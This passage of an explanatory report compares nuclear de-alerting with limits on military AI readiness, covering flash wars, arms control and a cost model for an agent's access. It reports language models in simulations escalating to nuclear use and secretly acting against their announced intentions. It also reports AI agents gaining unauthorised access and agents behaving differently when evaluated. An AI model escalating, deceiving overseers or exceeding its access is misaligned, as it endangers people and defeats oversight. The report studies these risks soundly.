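The 1994 agreement between Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton achieved far less. They agreed to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries, but commanders could reload the target coordinates within seconds. The agreement didn't even prevent harm from an accidental Russian launch, because a missile without a programmed target would automatically return to its main wartime target. Blair and Panofsky (2007) wrote that the two sides were still aiming thousands of weapons at each other, contrary to popular belief.

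Other states have pressed for more through the United Nations. In December 2007 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons. It recognised that high readiness raised the risk of use, including accidental use, according to UN News' *General Assembly seeks to minimize threat posed by nuclear weapons* (2007). Support grew over the next decade. The UN General Assembly's *Decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems* (2010) passed by 157 votes to 3, with 22 abstentions. The 2014 version passed by 166 to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2018 version by 175 to 5, with 5 abstentions.

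Which countries voted against the resolutions matters more than the vote totals, because the resolutions aren't binding. France, Russia, Britain and the United States cast the four votes against in 2014. At an early committee vote, Britain's ambassador for disarmament, John Duncan, had said that much de-alerting had already happened and that the number of weapons and their spread to other countries were more urgent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN c'tee*. Britain had some grounds to say so, since its submarines had been on several days' notice to fire since 1998. The argument is much weaker for the United States and Russia, which had hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes.

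The UN General Assembly adopted its eighth resolution on the subject, *Decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems* (2020), but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) lists no such draft for 2024. The request to lower alert levels has also appeared in a broader disarmament resolution that Japan sponsors every year. In the 2025 text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly called on states to keep nuclear weapons at "the lowest possible alert levels". That resolution passed by 147 votes to 5, with 26 abstentions.

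In October 2026 a General Assembly committee approved Japan's latest resolution by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were among the opponents, and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Japan's resolutions also cover disputed subjects such as transparency and disarmament negotiations, and a government may object to any of them, so the result should not be read as a vote on alert levels alone.

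### The race to re-alert

Critics of de-alerting worry most that a crisis could set off a race to re-alert. Suppose two states have each disabled 500 silo missiles. One secretly begins to restore them at a rate of 25 an hour, and the other notices after four hours. The first state then has 100 missiles ready and the second has none. If each missile carries ten warheads, the first state can aim two at each of its rival's 500 silos. Both governments can foresee this, so each has a reason to start re-alerting at the first sign of trouble, even if neither wants a war.

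A president may also put off re-alerting for too long, fearing that it will look like preparation for an attack. Critics add that if some de-alerted weapons survived a first strike, the attacker could destroy them in a follow-up strike before they were ready to launch.

When both sides keep their missiles on high alert, the side that fires first may destroy the other's in their silos, which is why each plans to launch on warning. After de-alerting, a race to launch first would take hours or weeks instead of minutes. Leaders could use that time to talk to each other, but it would also be dangerous, because one side might be readier than the other.

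Little historical evidence shows which effect is stronger. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, and Soviet leaders chose not to respond in kind. A higher alert therefore doesn't always set off a race. But both countries already had missiles ready to fire and submarines at sea, so Soviet leaders had less reason to panic than if their whole force had been disabled.

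The best reply to the critics is to keep a force that an attacker can't destroy. Under the plan by Blair and colleagues, six American submarines with up to 576 warheads would remain hidden at sea. A state that won the race to put its weapons back on alert and destroyed every silo could still lose its cities. A submarine that nobody can find can take a day to prepare its missiles and still deter an attack, so it doesn't add to the risk of a hasty launch.

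The reply was much stronger for the United States than for Russia, which usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea in 1997. The plan would have left Russia with 128 to 400 warheads on those two submarines and up to 18 on trucks hidden in the countryside. An attacker that tracked and destroyed both submarines would have eliminated almost all of this hidden force. Someone must also be able to give the reserve orders, and the vulnerability of leaders and command posts was one of the original reasons for launch on warning. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could make states doubt their ability to retaliate. That doubt would strengthen the case for keeping other missiles on high alert.

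Another reply is to make re-alerting slow for both sides. This works only if each side would notice the other's preparations before they were complete. If returning warheads to missiles takes three weeks and satellites spot the work within two days, the rival has 19 days to respond. If crews can remove safety pins in two hours and inspectors come a few times a year, the rival gets no warning. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that would report by satellite if someone replaced a missing part. Such seals could shorten detection to minutes, though a faulty one might start a race to re-alert by mistake. Slow reversal therefore works well for warheads in storage, but poorly for safety pins and for submarines at sea.

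A state can also rely less on striking first. Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to begin by taking off alert the weapons that most threatened Russia's silos, including the ten-warhead MX. In the earlier example, if the attacker's 100 missiles carried one warhead each instead of ten, they could strike only 50 of the 500 silos, and a four-hour lead would help the attacker far less. A promise not to strike first is much weaker on its own, because a government can break it in minutes without visible preparation.

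Science for Peace argues that a decision to stop launching on warning needs no verification, and this is largely right. A state that waits for a nuclear explosion before it retaliates is immediately safer from its own false alarms, whatever its rival does. It remains exposed to its rival's false alarms, and waiting is viable only if enough of its forces and command would survive an attack.

The American bombers stayed off routine alert for at least a quarter century, partly because returning them to it meant taking weapons out of storage and loading them at air bases that satellites could watch. The United States also had submarines at sea while the bombers were off alert. The calmer politics of the 1990s helped, but detargeting, which began in the same period, never protected either side because commanders could reverse it in seconds without the other side knowing. De-alerting is most likely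 to survive a crisis when it takes a long time to reverse, the rival can see the reversal begin, and each side has a reserve that would survive an attack even if it noticed the reversal too late.

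## Whether rival militaries can lower AI readiness together

Rival militaries could want to slow their AI systems for the same reason as their missiles, to avoid a war that neither government chose. Paul Scharre warned in *Army of None* of a "flash war", a term modelled on the flash crash of 2010. In such a war, two automated forces would react to each other faster than their commanders could interpret events.

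### How a flash war could start

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. The argument goes like this:

1. Each navy authorises its drones in advance to answer certain threats, because a drone that waits for a person may not survive.
2. One drone mistakes a fishing boat's radar for a targeting signal and fires, hitting a rival drone nearby.
3. The rival's software registers an attack and fires back, as its rules allow.
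4. That reply triggers the first navy's rules, and the exchange continues.
5. Commanders find out after both sides have suffered losses.
6. They must now decide what to do about those losses, and each side believes the other attacked first.

After the first mistake, every drone follows its instructions, much as the trading programs did in 2010.

How far the exchange goes depends partly on how long it runs and how strong the replies are. If each reply takes two seconds and commanders need five minutes to step in, the software replies 150 times before they do. Suppose one navy's replies are *a* times as strong as the attack they answer, and the other's are *b* times as strong. Each full round then multiplies the violence by *a* × *b*, so the violence grows only if *a* × *b* is greater than 1. If both navies reply at 1.5 times, the tenth reply is about 58 times as strong as the first shot. If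 one of them replies at 0.6 times, *a* × *b* is 0.9 and the exchange gradually dies out. Real forces don't reply in such neat proportions, but the calculation shows that restraint on one side can be enough to stop the escalation.

Distance also slows the process. A missile like the one in the earlier example takes 83 seconds to fly 25 kilometres, so the same commanders would face three or four exchanges instead of 150. A flash war is therefore most plausible with cyber attacks, jamming and drones at close range. No war is known to have started this way, and the reasons to take the danger seriously come from markets, weapons accidents and games.

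### Whether AI gives leaders less time or more

AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if people still make every decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how, if AI speeds up conventional fighting, a government may fear losing its forces or leaders before it can make a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to launch. The fear alone could cause this, even if the fighting would have been slower than the government feared.

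Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, also gives the opposite argument. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner could leave more time to check the warning. If software took one minute to assess a warning, instead of the three or four that American personnel have, it would free two or three minutes of a missile's 25-minute flight.

A faster first alarm would benefit leaders only if the military spent the extra minutes on checking. The officers who caught NORAD's false alarm in 1979 needed about six minutes to consult the radars and satellites directly. An earlier alarm would have helped them unless the launch deadline had also moved earlier. Warning software also has to learn from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones, so its users would have good reason to want a second source. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say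 which effect will be larger, since militaries have barely begun to use modern AI in nuclear systems.

### A wargame with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes the best-known game to test automated escalation. Human players led countries in a fictional East Asian crisis and could choose how much autonomy to give the autonomous systems in their forces. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

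Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve. If a higher setting is a way to threaten a rival, a government that lowers its own during a crisis may appear to be backing down. It would be easier for rivals to agree on a low setting before a crisis, when nobody is watching for signs of weakness.

The RAND team called its work exploratory, and the result comes from a single game. The designers had to decide how the imaginary systems would behave, and the players knew that nobody would die. The game shows a way automated forces could escalate a crisis, but not how likely that is.

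### Nuclear crises played by language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run simulated countries that could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

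*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

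Every game included nuclear threats or posturing. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing.

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents in which the program raised an already severe choice by GPT-5.2 to full nuclear war. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, at 950 on a scale where full nuclear war is 1,000. An accident of the same size after a diplomatic protest would have done far less harm. Two cases are too few to give a rate, but they illustrate the danger of keeping forces one small step from their most destructive action.

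GPT-5.2 also became much more aggressive in scenarios with a deadline, where the median of its highest level in each game rose from 175 to 900. Payne notes that these scenarios differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain all of the rise. The deadline was the turn on which the game ended and the losing side lost for good, unlike the few minutes a leader has after a missile warning. The result is better evidence about a leader who expects defeat than about one who has to decide quickly.

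A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. The crisis scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but threatened it in 8% to 22%.

The two studies counted different things, which explains part of the gap. Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model chose nuclear use at random on 2% of turns, it would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28), which is still far below 64%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design, because Payne's players had a rival to beat and a growing history of threats and betrayals, whereas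 each of Jensen's questions stood alone. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so different models can't be the whole explanation. Nobody appears to have published a replication of Payne's experiment.

### What these choices reveal about a real adviser

A military is more likely to use a language model to advise officers than to command, and the simulations can reveal weaknesses in such an adviser. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite.

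The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, so it isn't necessarily a bias. Answers that change with the language are harder to defend. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same fictional crisis in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

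These studies don't measure how often a deployed AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. In Touchent's game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, and all nine took part only when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A military's system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its answers, and officers might ignore its advice. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to people, so their results can't show whether a human adviser would have been more cautious. Max Lamparth and colleagues did include national security experts in a separate study of a US–China crisis without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

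The language-model games also don't test the flash-war argument, because they ran in rounds and a model gained nothing by answering faster than its rival. To learn how its systems would behave in a fast exchange, a military has to run them against a simulated rival at full speed, many times, with a small error introduced at the start.

### How much risk a state will accept

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to use AI dangerously depends mostly on its confidence in its second-strike forces, the weapons that could survive an attack and strike back. A state with submarines that nobody can find has little to gain from risky automation, but one that fears losing its forces in the first hour of a war may accept a higher chance of error in return for speed. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to do this than the United States.

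If Horowitz is right, the United States could make a rival's AI less dangerous without any agreement about AI, by not threatening the rival's ability to retaliate. Using AI to track Chinese or Russian submarines might give the US Navy an advantage but push China or Russia towards faster, more automatic responses. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work soon, because it would need vast numbers of sensors and better batteries. But a government may react the same way if it only believes its submarines are exposed. He presents his argument as a theory to be tested against future evidence.

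Others think the danger is exaggerated because leaders don't want to give up control of nuclear weapons. Militaries want their weapons to work only when ordered, and a leader who hands the decision to software loses the option to wait. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will control any decision to use the weapons.

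The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the main evidence against this view. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Horowitz adds that an autocrat who distrusts his own officers may prefer software, which can't refuse an order. Even if every leader keeps the final decision on using nuclear weapons, automated conventional forces could still start a war in which leaders face that decision.

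The military argument against restraint is that it risks defeat by a faster rival. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, wanted forces to operate at "machine speed" so that they could act before an opponent had finished deciding. The argument is plainly correct for some tasks. The ship that had four seconds for each of 20 incoming missiles had no time for people to deliberate, and no navy would sign an agreement that required such a delay.

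However, a navy could let its systems intercept missiles automatically but require a person's approval before firing back at the ship that launched them. The enemy ship may launch again while the person decides, but this is a much smaller military disadvantage than fighting without automatic defences. Requiring approval would also break the chain of escalation at step 3 of the flash-war argument.

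### Why software is harder to hold back than missiles

The nuclear record suggested three conditions under which lowered readiness is likely to survive a crisis. Military AI meets none of them easily.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal takes a long time | Returning stored warheads to missiles takes weeks | Restoring a permission takes seconds |
| A rival can see reversal begin | Satellites can watch storage sites and silos | A changed setting leaves nothing to photograph |
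| Each side has a reserve that would survive | Submarines at sea | Nobody has agreed what would count |

Software permissions resemble the target coordinates that Yeltsin and Clinton removed from their missiles in 1994. A commander can restore either in seconds without the other side knowing. One software update could also change the permissions on every drone in a fleet at once, whereas missile crews have to visit silos one by one.

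Rivals can't learn much about a system's autonomy by looking at the equipment. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can look the same as one that doesn't. It may even behave the same way if the person always approves within a second. Horowitz accepts that outsiders will always be somewhat unsure how autonomous a system is.

Arms inspectors have solved a similar problem. The INF treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The missiles carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, argue that nothing comparable exists for AI. Nuclear inspectors measure something physical that experts on both sides can check, while methods for examining the inside of a neural network aren't yet good enough to convince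 everyone.

Inspectors who read the software might learn how to defeat the weapon, which gives its owner a strong reason to refuse them. The owner could also install a different version after they left. Sealed hardware that reports what software is running might help eventually, but each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it and that it wasn't also a spying device.

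The reserve is difficult to define because AI is not a single kind of weapon. For network defence, the reserve might be people with clean computers that they keep offline. For a drone fleet, it might be crewed aircraft. Extra copies of the same software are a poor reserve, since a flaw that disables one may disable them all. Horowitz's argument suggests that a state's existing nuclear-armed submarines may already provide much of the reserve it needs. A government that knows it can still retaliate after losing a fast conventional battle has less reason to automate that battle, although few governments would treat nuclear retaliation as a substitute for holding a disputed island.

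### Limits that a rival could check

States can still limit things that are easier to observe than software. Horowitz classes such limits as confidence-building measures, which rivals developed during the Cold War to make accidental war less likely. These measures are usually less formal than treaties, and limits on military readiness have long been a common type.

Keeping weapons at a distance can replace a software delay. If the two navies in the disputed strait kept their armed drones at least 200 kilometres from it, drones that fly at 100 kilometres an hour would need two hours to arrive, however quickly their software could act. Radar and patrol aircraft could detect a large movement. Small drones hidden on cargo ships would be much harder to find, so the limit would work better for large aircraft and warships than for swarms.

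Governments could also promise to keep crews on any aircraft or submarine that carries nuclear weapons. This promise would be easier to check than one about code, because cockpits and living quarters are physical. The United States chose to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber, while Russia has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon. Russia would probably refuse a rule that banned Poseidon, especially if it sees the torpedo as insurance against American missile defences.

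A launcher could have a switch in its firing circuit that a person must turn before it can fire. Inspectors could test the switch without seeing the targeting software. Horowitz suggests that rivals share similar safety technology, as a modern version of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. He admits that nobody has worked out how to do this for AI without also making the rival's weapons more effective. A wired switch avoids that problem better than shared code would, but crews can leave it on throughout a crisis, which is when the switch matters most.

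### Telling a rival about an accident

An accident is much less dangerous if the other side knows it was one. In Payne's games, the victim of an accidental escalation saw only the attack. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement set rules for ships operating close together and ways to notify the other side. He says it only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

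A government's warning that its software has malfunctioned is hard to believe, because a government that attacked on purpose could say the same. The most convincing evidence would be that the attack stops. A military that can stand its system down within minutes can say when the activity will end, and the victim can see whether it does. Without that ability, a military may not be believed even when it is telling the truth.

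The sender of a warning also has to know that the AI system is its own. OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face intruders as its own agents a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, and it took 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. A hotline between governments would have carried no warning during either delay. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. He suggested that unauthorised access by an AI agent might be one trigger for a report.

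Incident channels are therefore most useful in slow accidents and in the aftermath of fast ones. The five-minute exchange between the two navies' drones would end before anyone could place a call. Officials could still call afterward and persuade the governments not to send more forces.

### What one side can do alone

A state can reduce the risk from its own mistakes without inspecting its rival. If its drones never fire without a person's approval, their software can't start a flash war by mistaking a fishing boat for a threat. The state remains exposed to its rival's errors, as it would if it alone gave up launch on warning.

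The first navy's restraint can also contain those errors. If the rival's drones reply at 1.5 times the strength of any attack, the spiral dies out as long as the first navy keeps its automatic replies below two-thirds of what it receives. If it intercepts attacks but doesn't automatically return fire, the exchange ends after the rival's first attack. The restrained navy takes more damage than it inflicts, and has to accept this before it knows whether the attack was an accident. The approach fails if the rival intended to attack, because a deliberate attacker doesn't need a reply to continue.

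For that reason, unilateral limits make most sense where a state can withstand the first attack. A navy can risk losing several cheap drones while an officer investigates, but it can't risk an aircraft carrier that way. A government may also abandon a private limit when a crisis begins, much as the RAND players raised their autonomy settings to signal resolve. Announcing the limit in peacetime and training crews to fight within it would make it harder to abandon on impulse.

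### What governments have agreed

By late November 2026, governments had made several general promises about military AI but had not agreed on any delay, rate limit or method of inspection.

| Agreement or process | Participants | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 60 countries | Testing, training and the ability to deactivate systems | Not binding |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Not binding |
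| Summit on responsible military AI, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | 20 general principles | Not binding |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Talks on AI risks and warnings of serious incidents | Not binding |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | Human involvement in military decisions, by the US account | No published text |
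| UN talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | 128 countries | Two more years to develop rules | Undecided |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to dealing with standing systems down. It asks states to be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. It sets no time limit and has no inspectors. China and Russia have not endorsed it, so the rivals the United States worries about most haven't made even a political commitment to follow it.

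In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not cover the software that detects an attack or suggests a response, so a president could keep to it and still act on a false warning from an AI system.

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the principles at the summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, Reuters reported. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", since each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself more than its adversaries do. This dilemma applies to limits that reduce military power, but much less to measures such as testing a stop command, which benefit a military whatever its rival does.

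The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that, before the convention's review conference in November, government experts had agreed on possible elements of a set of rules but not on whether the rules would be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and that any one country can block a decision.

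The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross considered it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. A binding treaty remains possible, but because it requires consensus, the countries with the most advanced weapons can veto it. Other states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, though probably without the major military powers.

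The United States and China began discussing AI separately, within trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. Neither government appears to have published an account of that round. On 10 or 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

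Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Both countries are competing for the lead in AI, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks the talks can help each government understand the risks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he described it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. China's official news agency gave an even vaguer account, reporting that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control",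 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The difference between "any" and "major" matters a great deal for a flash war. If a person must take part in every military decision, the rule forbids automatic return fire and many missile defences that both countries already use. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, an admiral could order a patrol through the strait and let the drones decide when to shoot. Both governments could comply with the understanding while their drones fought each other.

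## Choosing the level of readiness for a given role

An operator can compare levels of readiness by estimating the harm each would cause in an average year:

Expected yearly loss = (mistaken actions a year × harm of each) + (urgent needs a year × chance that delay matters × harm of delay) + running cost

An urgent need is an occasion when the system ought to act quickly. The running cost is the extra staff time and equipment that a level requires. Nobody can put exact numbers on these terms, but people who disagree about a system can at least find out which number they disagree about.

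### An example from a power grid

Suppose a grid company has an agent that can change settings on its equipment. The numbers here are invented, and a unit of loss could stand for any sum, such as $100,000.

If the agent has standing access, the engineers expect one serious mistaken action every 50 years, or 0.02 a year, doing 500 units of harm. If it has to request access for each task and an engineer checks the request, they expect one every 250 years. Twice a year, though, the grid needs an urgent change, and one time in ten the wait does 20 units of harm. The engineers' time counts as another 1 unit a year.

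| Yearly loss | Standing access | Access on request |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken actions | 0.02 × 500 = 10 | 0.004 × 500 = 2 |
| Late actions | 0 | 2 × 0.1 × 20 = 4 |
| Running cost | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

Access on request is better here, but not by much. If a harmful delay caused a loss of 35 units instead of 20, both arrangements would lose 10 units a year. If the grid had ten urgent needs a year instead of two, access on request would lose 2 + 10 × 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 23 units, and standing access would be better. With the other numbers unchanged, the two are equal at 3.5 urgent needs a year.

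The company could also split the role. Suppose small, reversible adjustments would meet eight of the ten urgent needs, and the agent had standing permission to make only those. If it made one bad adjustment every five years, at a cost of 5 units, that would add 1 unit a year. The larger changes would still cost 2 units in mistakes and 4 in delays. With a running cost of 1.5, the total is 8.5, which is below both 10 and 23.

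### What the estimates leave out

The least certain estimates are the rates of rare mistakes. By the 3/n rule used earlier for stand-down drills, the company would need 150 years without a mistake to show that standing access causes fewer than 0.02 mistakes a year. Yet if both mistake rates were 37.5% lower than the engineers estimated, the two arrangements would cost the same.

The company can still compare how much it could lose by making the wrong choice. If both error rates are ten times higher than estimated, it loses 100 units a year with standing access and 25 with access on request. If both are ten times lower, it loses 1 and 5.2. Wrongly choosing standing access could therefore lose it an extra 75 units a year, compared with about 4 for wrongly choosing access on request, which is a good reason to start with the lower level when nobody knows the rates.

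Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, notes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, whereas controlling a nuclear plant requires failure rates of around one in a million. A system that is wrong 6% of the time fails 60,000 times as often as the plant allows. Showing a rate of one in a million by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure. Bye suggests that the safety case could rest on conventional back-up systems instead of the AI.

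A good record may also be weak evidence of how the next model will behave, since an update can change an agent's behavior in untested situations. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that, even without an update, agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

Many companies may also use the same model. Suppose 100 grid companies give it standing access. If its failures at different companies are independent, about two companies have a serious one each year, and the total loss averages 1,000 units a year. If a shared flaw instead makes all 100 fail together every 50 years, the yearly average is still 1,000, but the whole loss of 50,000 comes at once. Repair crews, spare parts and power from neighbours would then run short everywhere. If the shortage doubled the harm at each site, the average loss would double too.

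One fault in a shared AI system can cause failures at every site that uses it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, warns of it where several reactor sites use the same AI system. Buying from different suppliers only partly solves the problem, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with agents that control equipment.

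One company's choice can also make its neighbours' work harder, and the company would miss this effect if it counted only its own losses. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations of a power grid in which more and more operators used AI. It reports that the whole grid's performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those who had it.

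The company would also leave out most of the harm to its customers. Suppose it pays for only a fifth of the damage from a mistaken action but bears all the damage from delays, because they affect its own equipment. Counting only its own costs, standing access costs 0.02 × 100 = 2 units a year and access on request costs 0.4 + 4 + 1 = 5.4. It would choose standing access, although access on request is better when everyone's losses are counted. A regulator therefore has reason to check whose losses the company counted, as well as its arithmetic.

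### A ceiling on irreversible acts

Because the estimates are so fragile, an operator might set a precautionary ceiling, a rule that an AI system may never carry out certain irreversible acts without a person's approval, whatever the expected losses. Without a ceiling, a manager who wants a faster system could lower the estimated error rate by a third and get the desired answer. An auditor can also check a ceiling more easily than a disputed probability. The ceiling applies to irreversible acts because discovering afterwards that the estimate was wrong would be of little use.

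The main objection is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. A warship that cannot fire until someone approves may be sunk. A ceiling could also block uses that protect people. The three nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that handles hazardous material in a sealed glove box, where a negligible risk of damaging the box may be worth accepting because workers receive less radiation.

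The ceiling makes most sense where the situation would still be recoverable after a delay. This is true for a state whose submarines would survive a nuclear attack, but not for a ship with missiles approaching. The nuclear regulators say that some failures could be so serious that using AI would be very hard to justify unless new methods of verification appear, though they don't propose a ban.

### Five roles compared

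The table applies these ideas to five roles. It assumes that nothing unusual is known about the system or its surroundings.

| Role | Access | Autonomy | Speed | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decision support | Copies of warning data over a one-way link, with no connection to launch systems | Advises only | Fast analysis, with the time saved spent on checking | Officers consult radars and satellites directly |
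| Missile defence | Standing connection to interceptors, but not to weapons that could strike back | Fires without approval only in an area and period that a commander has set | Seconds | Crews fire by hand and use jamming and decoys |
| Cyber defence | Standing permission to read network data and isolate laptops, with access on request for servers | Acts and reports on laptops, waits for approval on servers | Immediate, up to an hourly cap | Analysts with clean computers that they keep offline |
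| Grid control | Data sent out one way, with write access on request through a gateway | Acts after approval | Minutes to hours | Conventional controllers, relays and manual switching |
| Military logistics | Only the records each task needs, with permission to place orders on request | Reorders routine supplies and reports, waits for approval to divert fuel, ammunition or medical stores | Daily batches that planners can cancel before dispatch | Stocks held by each unit, and planning by hand |

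In nuclear decision support, no plausible gain in speed is worth even a small chance of a mistaken launch, so the AI should not be connected to launch systems, however well it performs. Its use as an adviser should depend on realistic trials that include false alarms. The military should use it more widely if officers reject more false alarms with its help and still recognise real attacks, and remove it if they reject fewer.

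In missile defence, the recommendation depends on how many friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby. Suppose the software mistakes one harmless aircraft in 100,000 for a missile. With 200 aircraft passing each day, a system left on automatic would fire at one of them about every 500 days. With two friendly flights a day in closed airspace, it would do so about once every 137 years. The same system could be well worth using on automatic at sea during a war even if it is too dangerous to use that way near a busy airport in peacetime. The software should also follow fixed rules that crews have tested, since a language model adds unpredictability without any obvious benefit in a task this narrow.

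For cyber defence, the most important unknown is the rate of false alarms. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, claims that the Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA. If this means that it catches nine infections in ten, and 100 of the Army's 100,000 laptops are infected, it would find 90 of them. If it also raised a false alarm on 1% of the healthy laptops, it would flag another 999, and only about 8% of the laptops an agent isolated would be infected. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, about 90% would be. The agent should therefore wait for an analyst before isolating even a laptop if the rate is 1%, but could isolate laptops immediately if it is one in 10,000.

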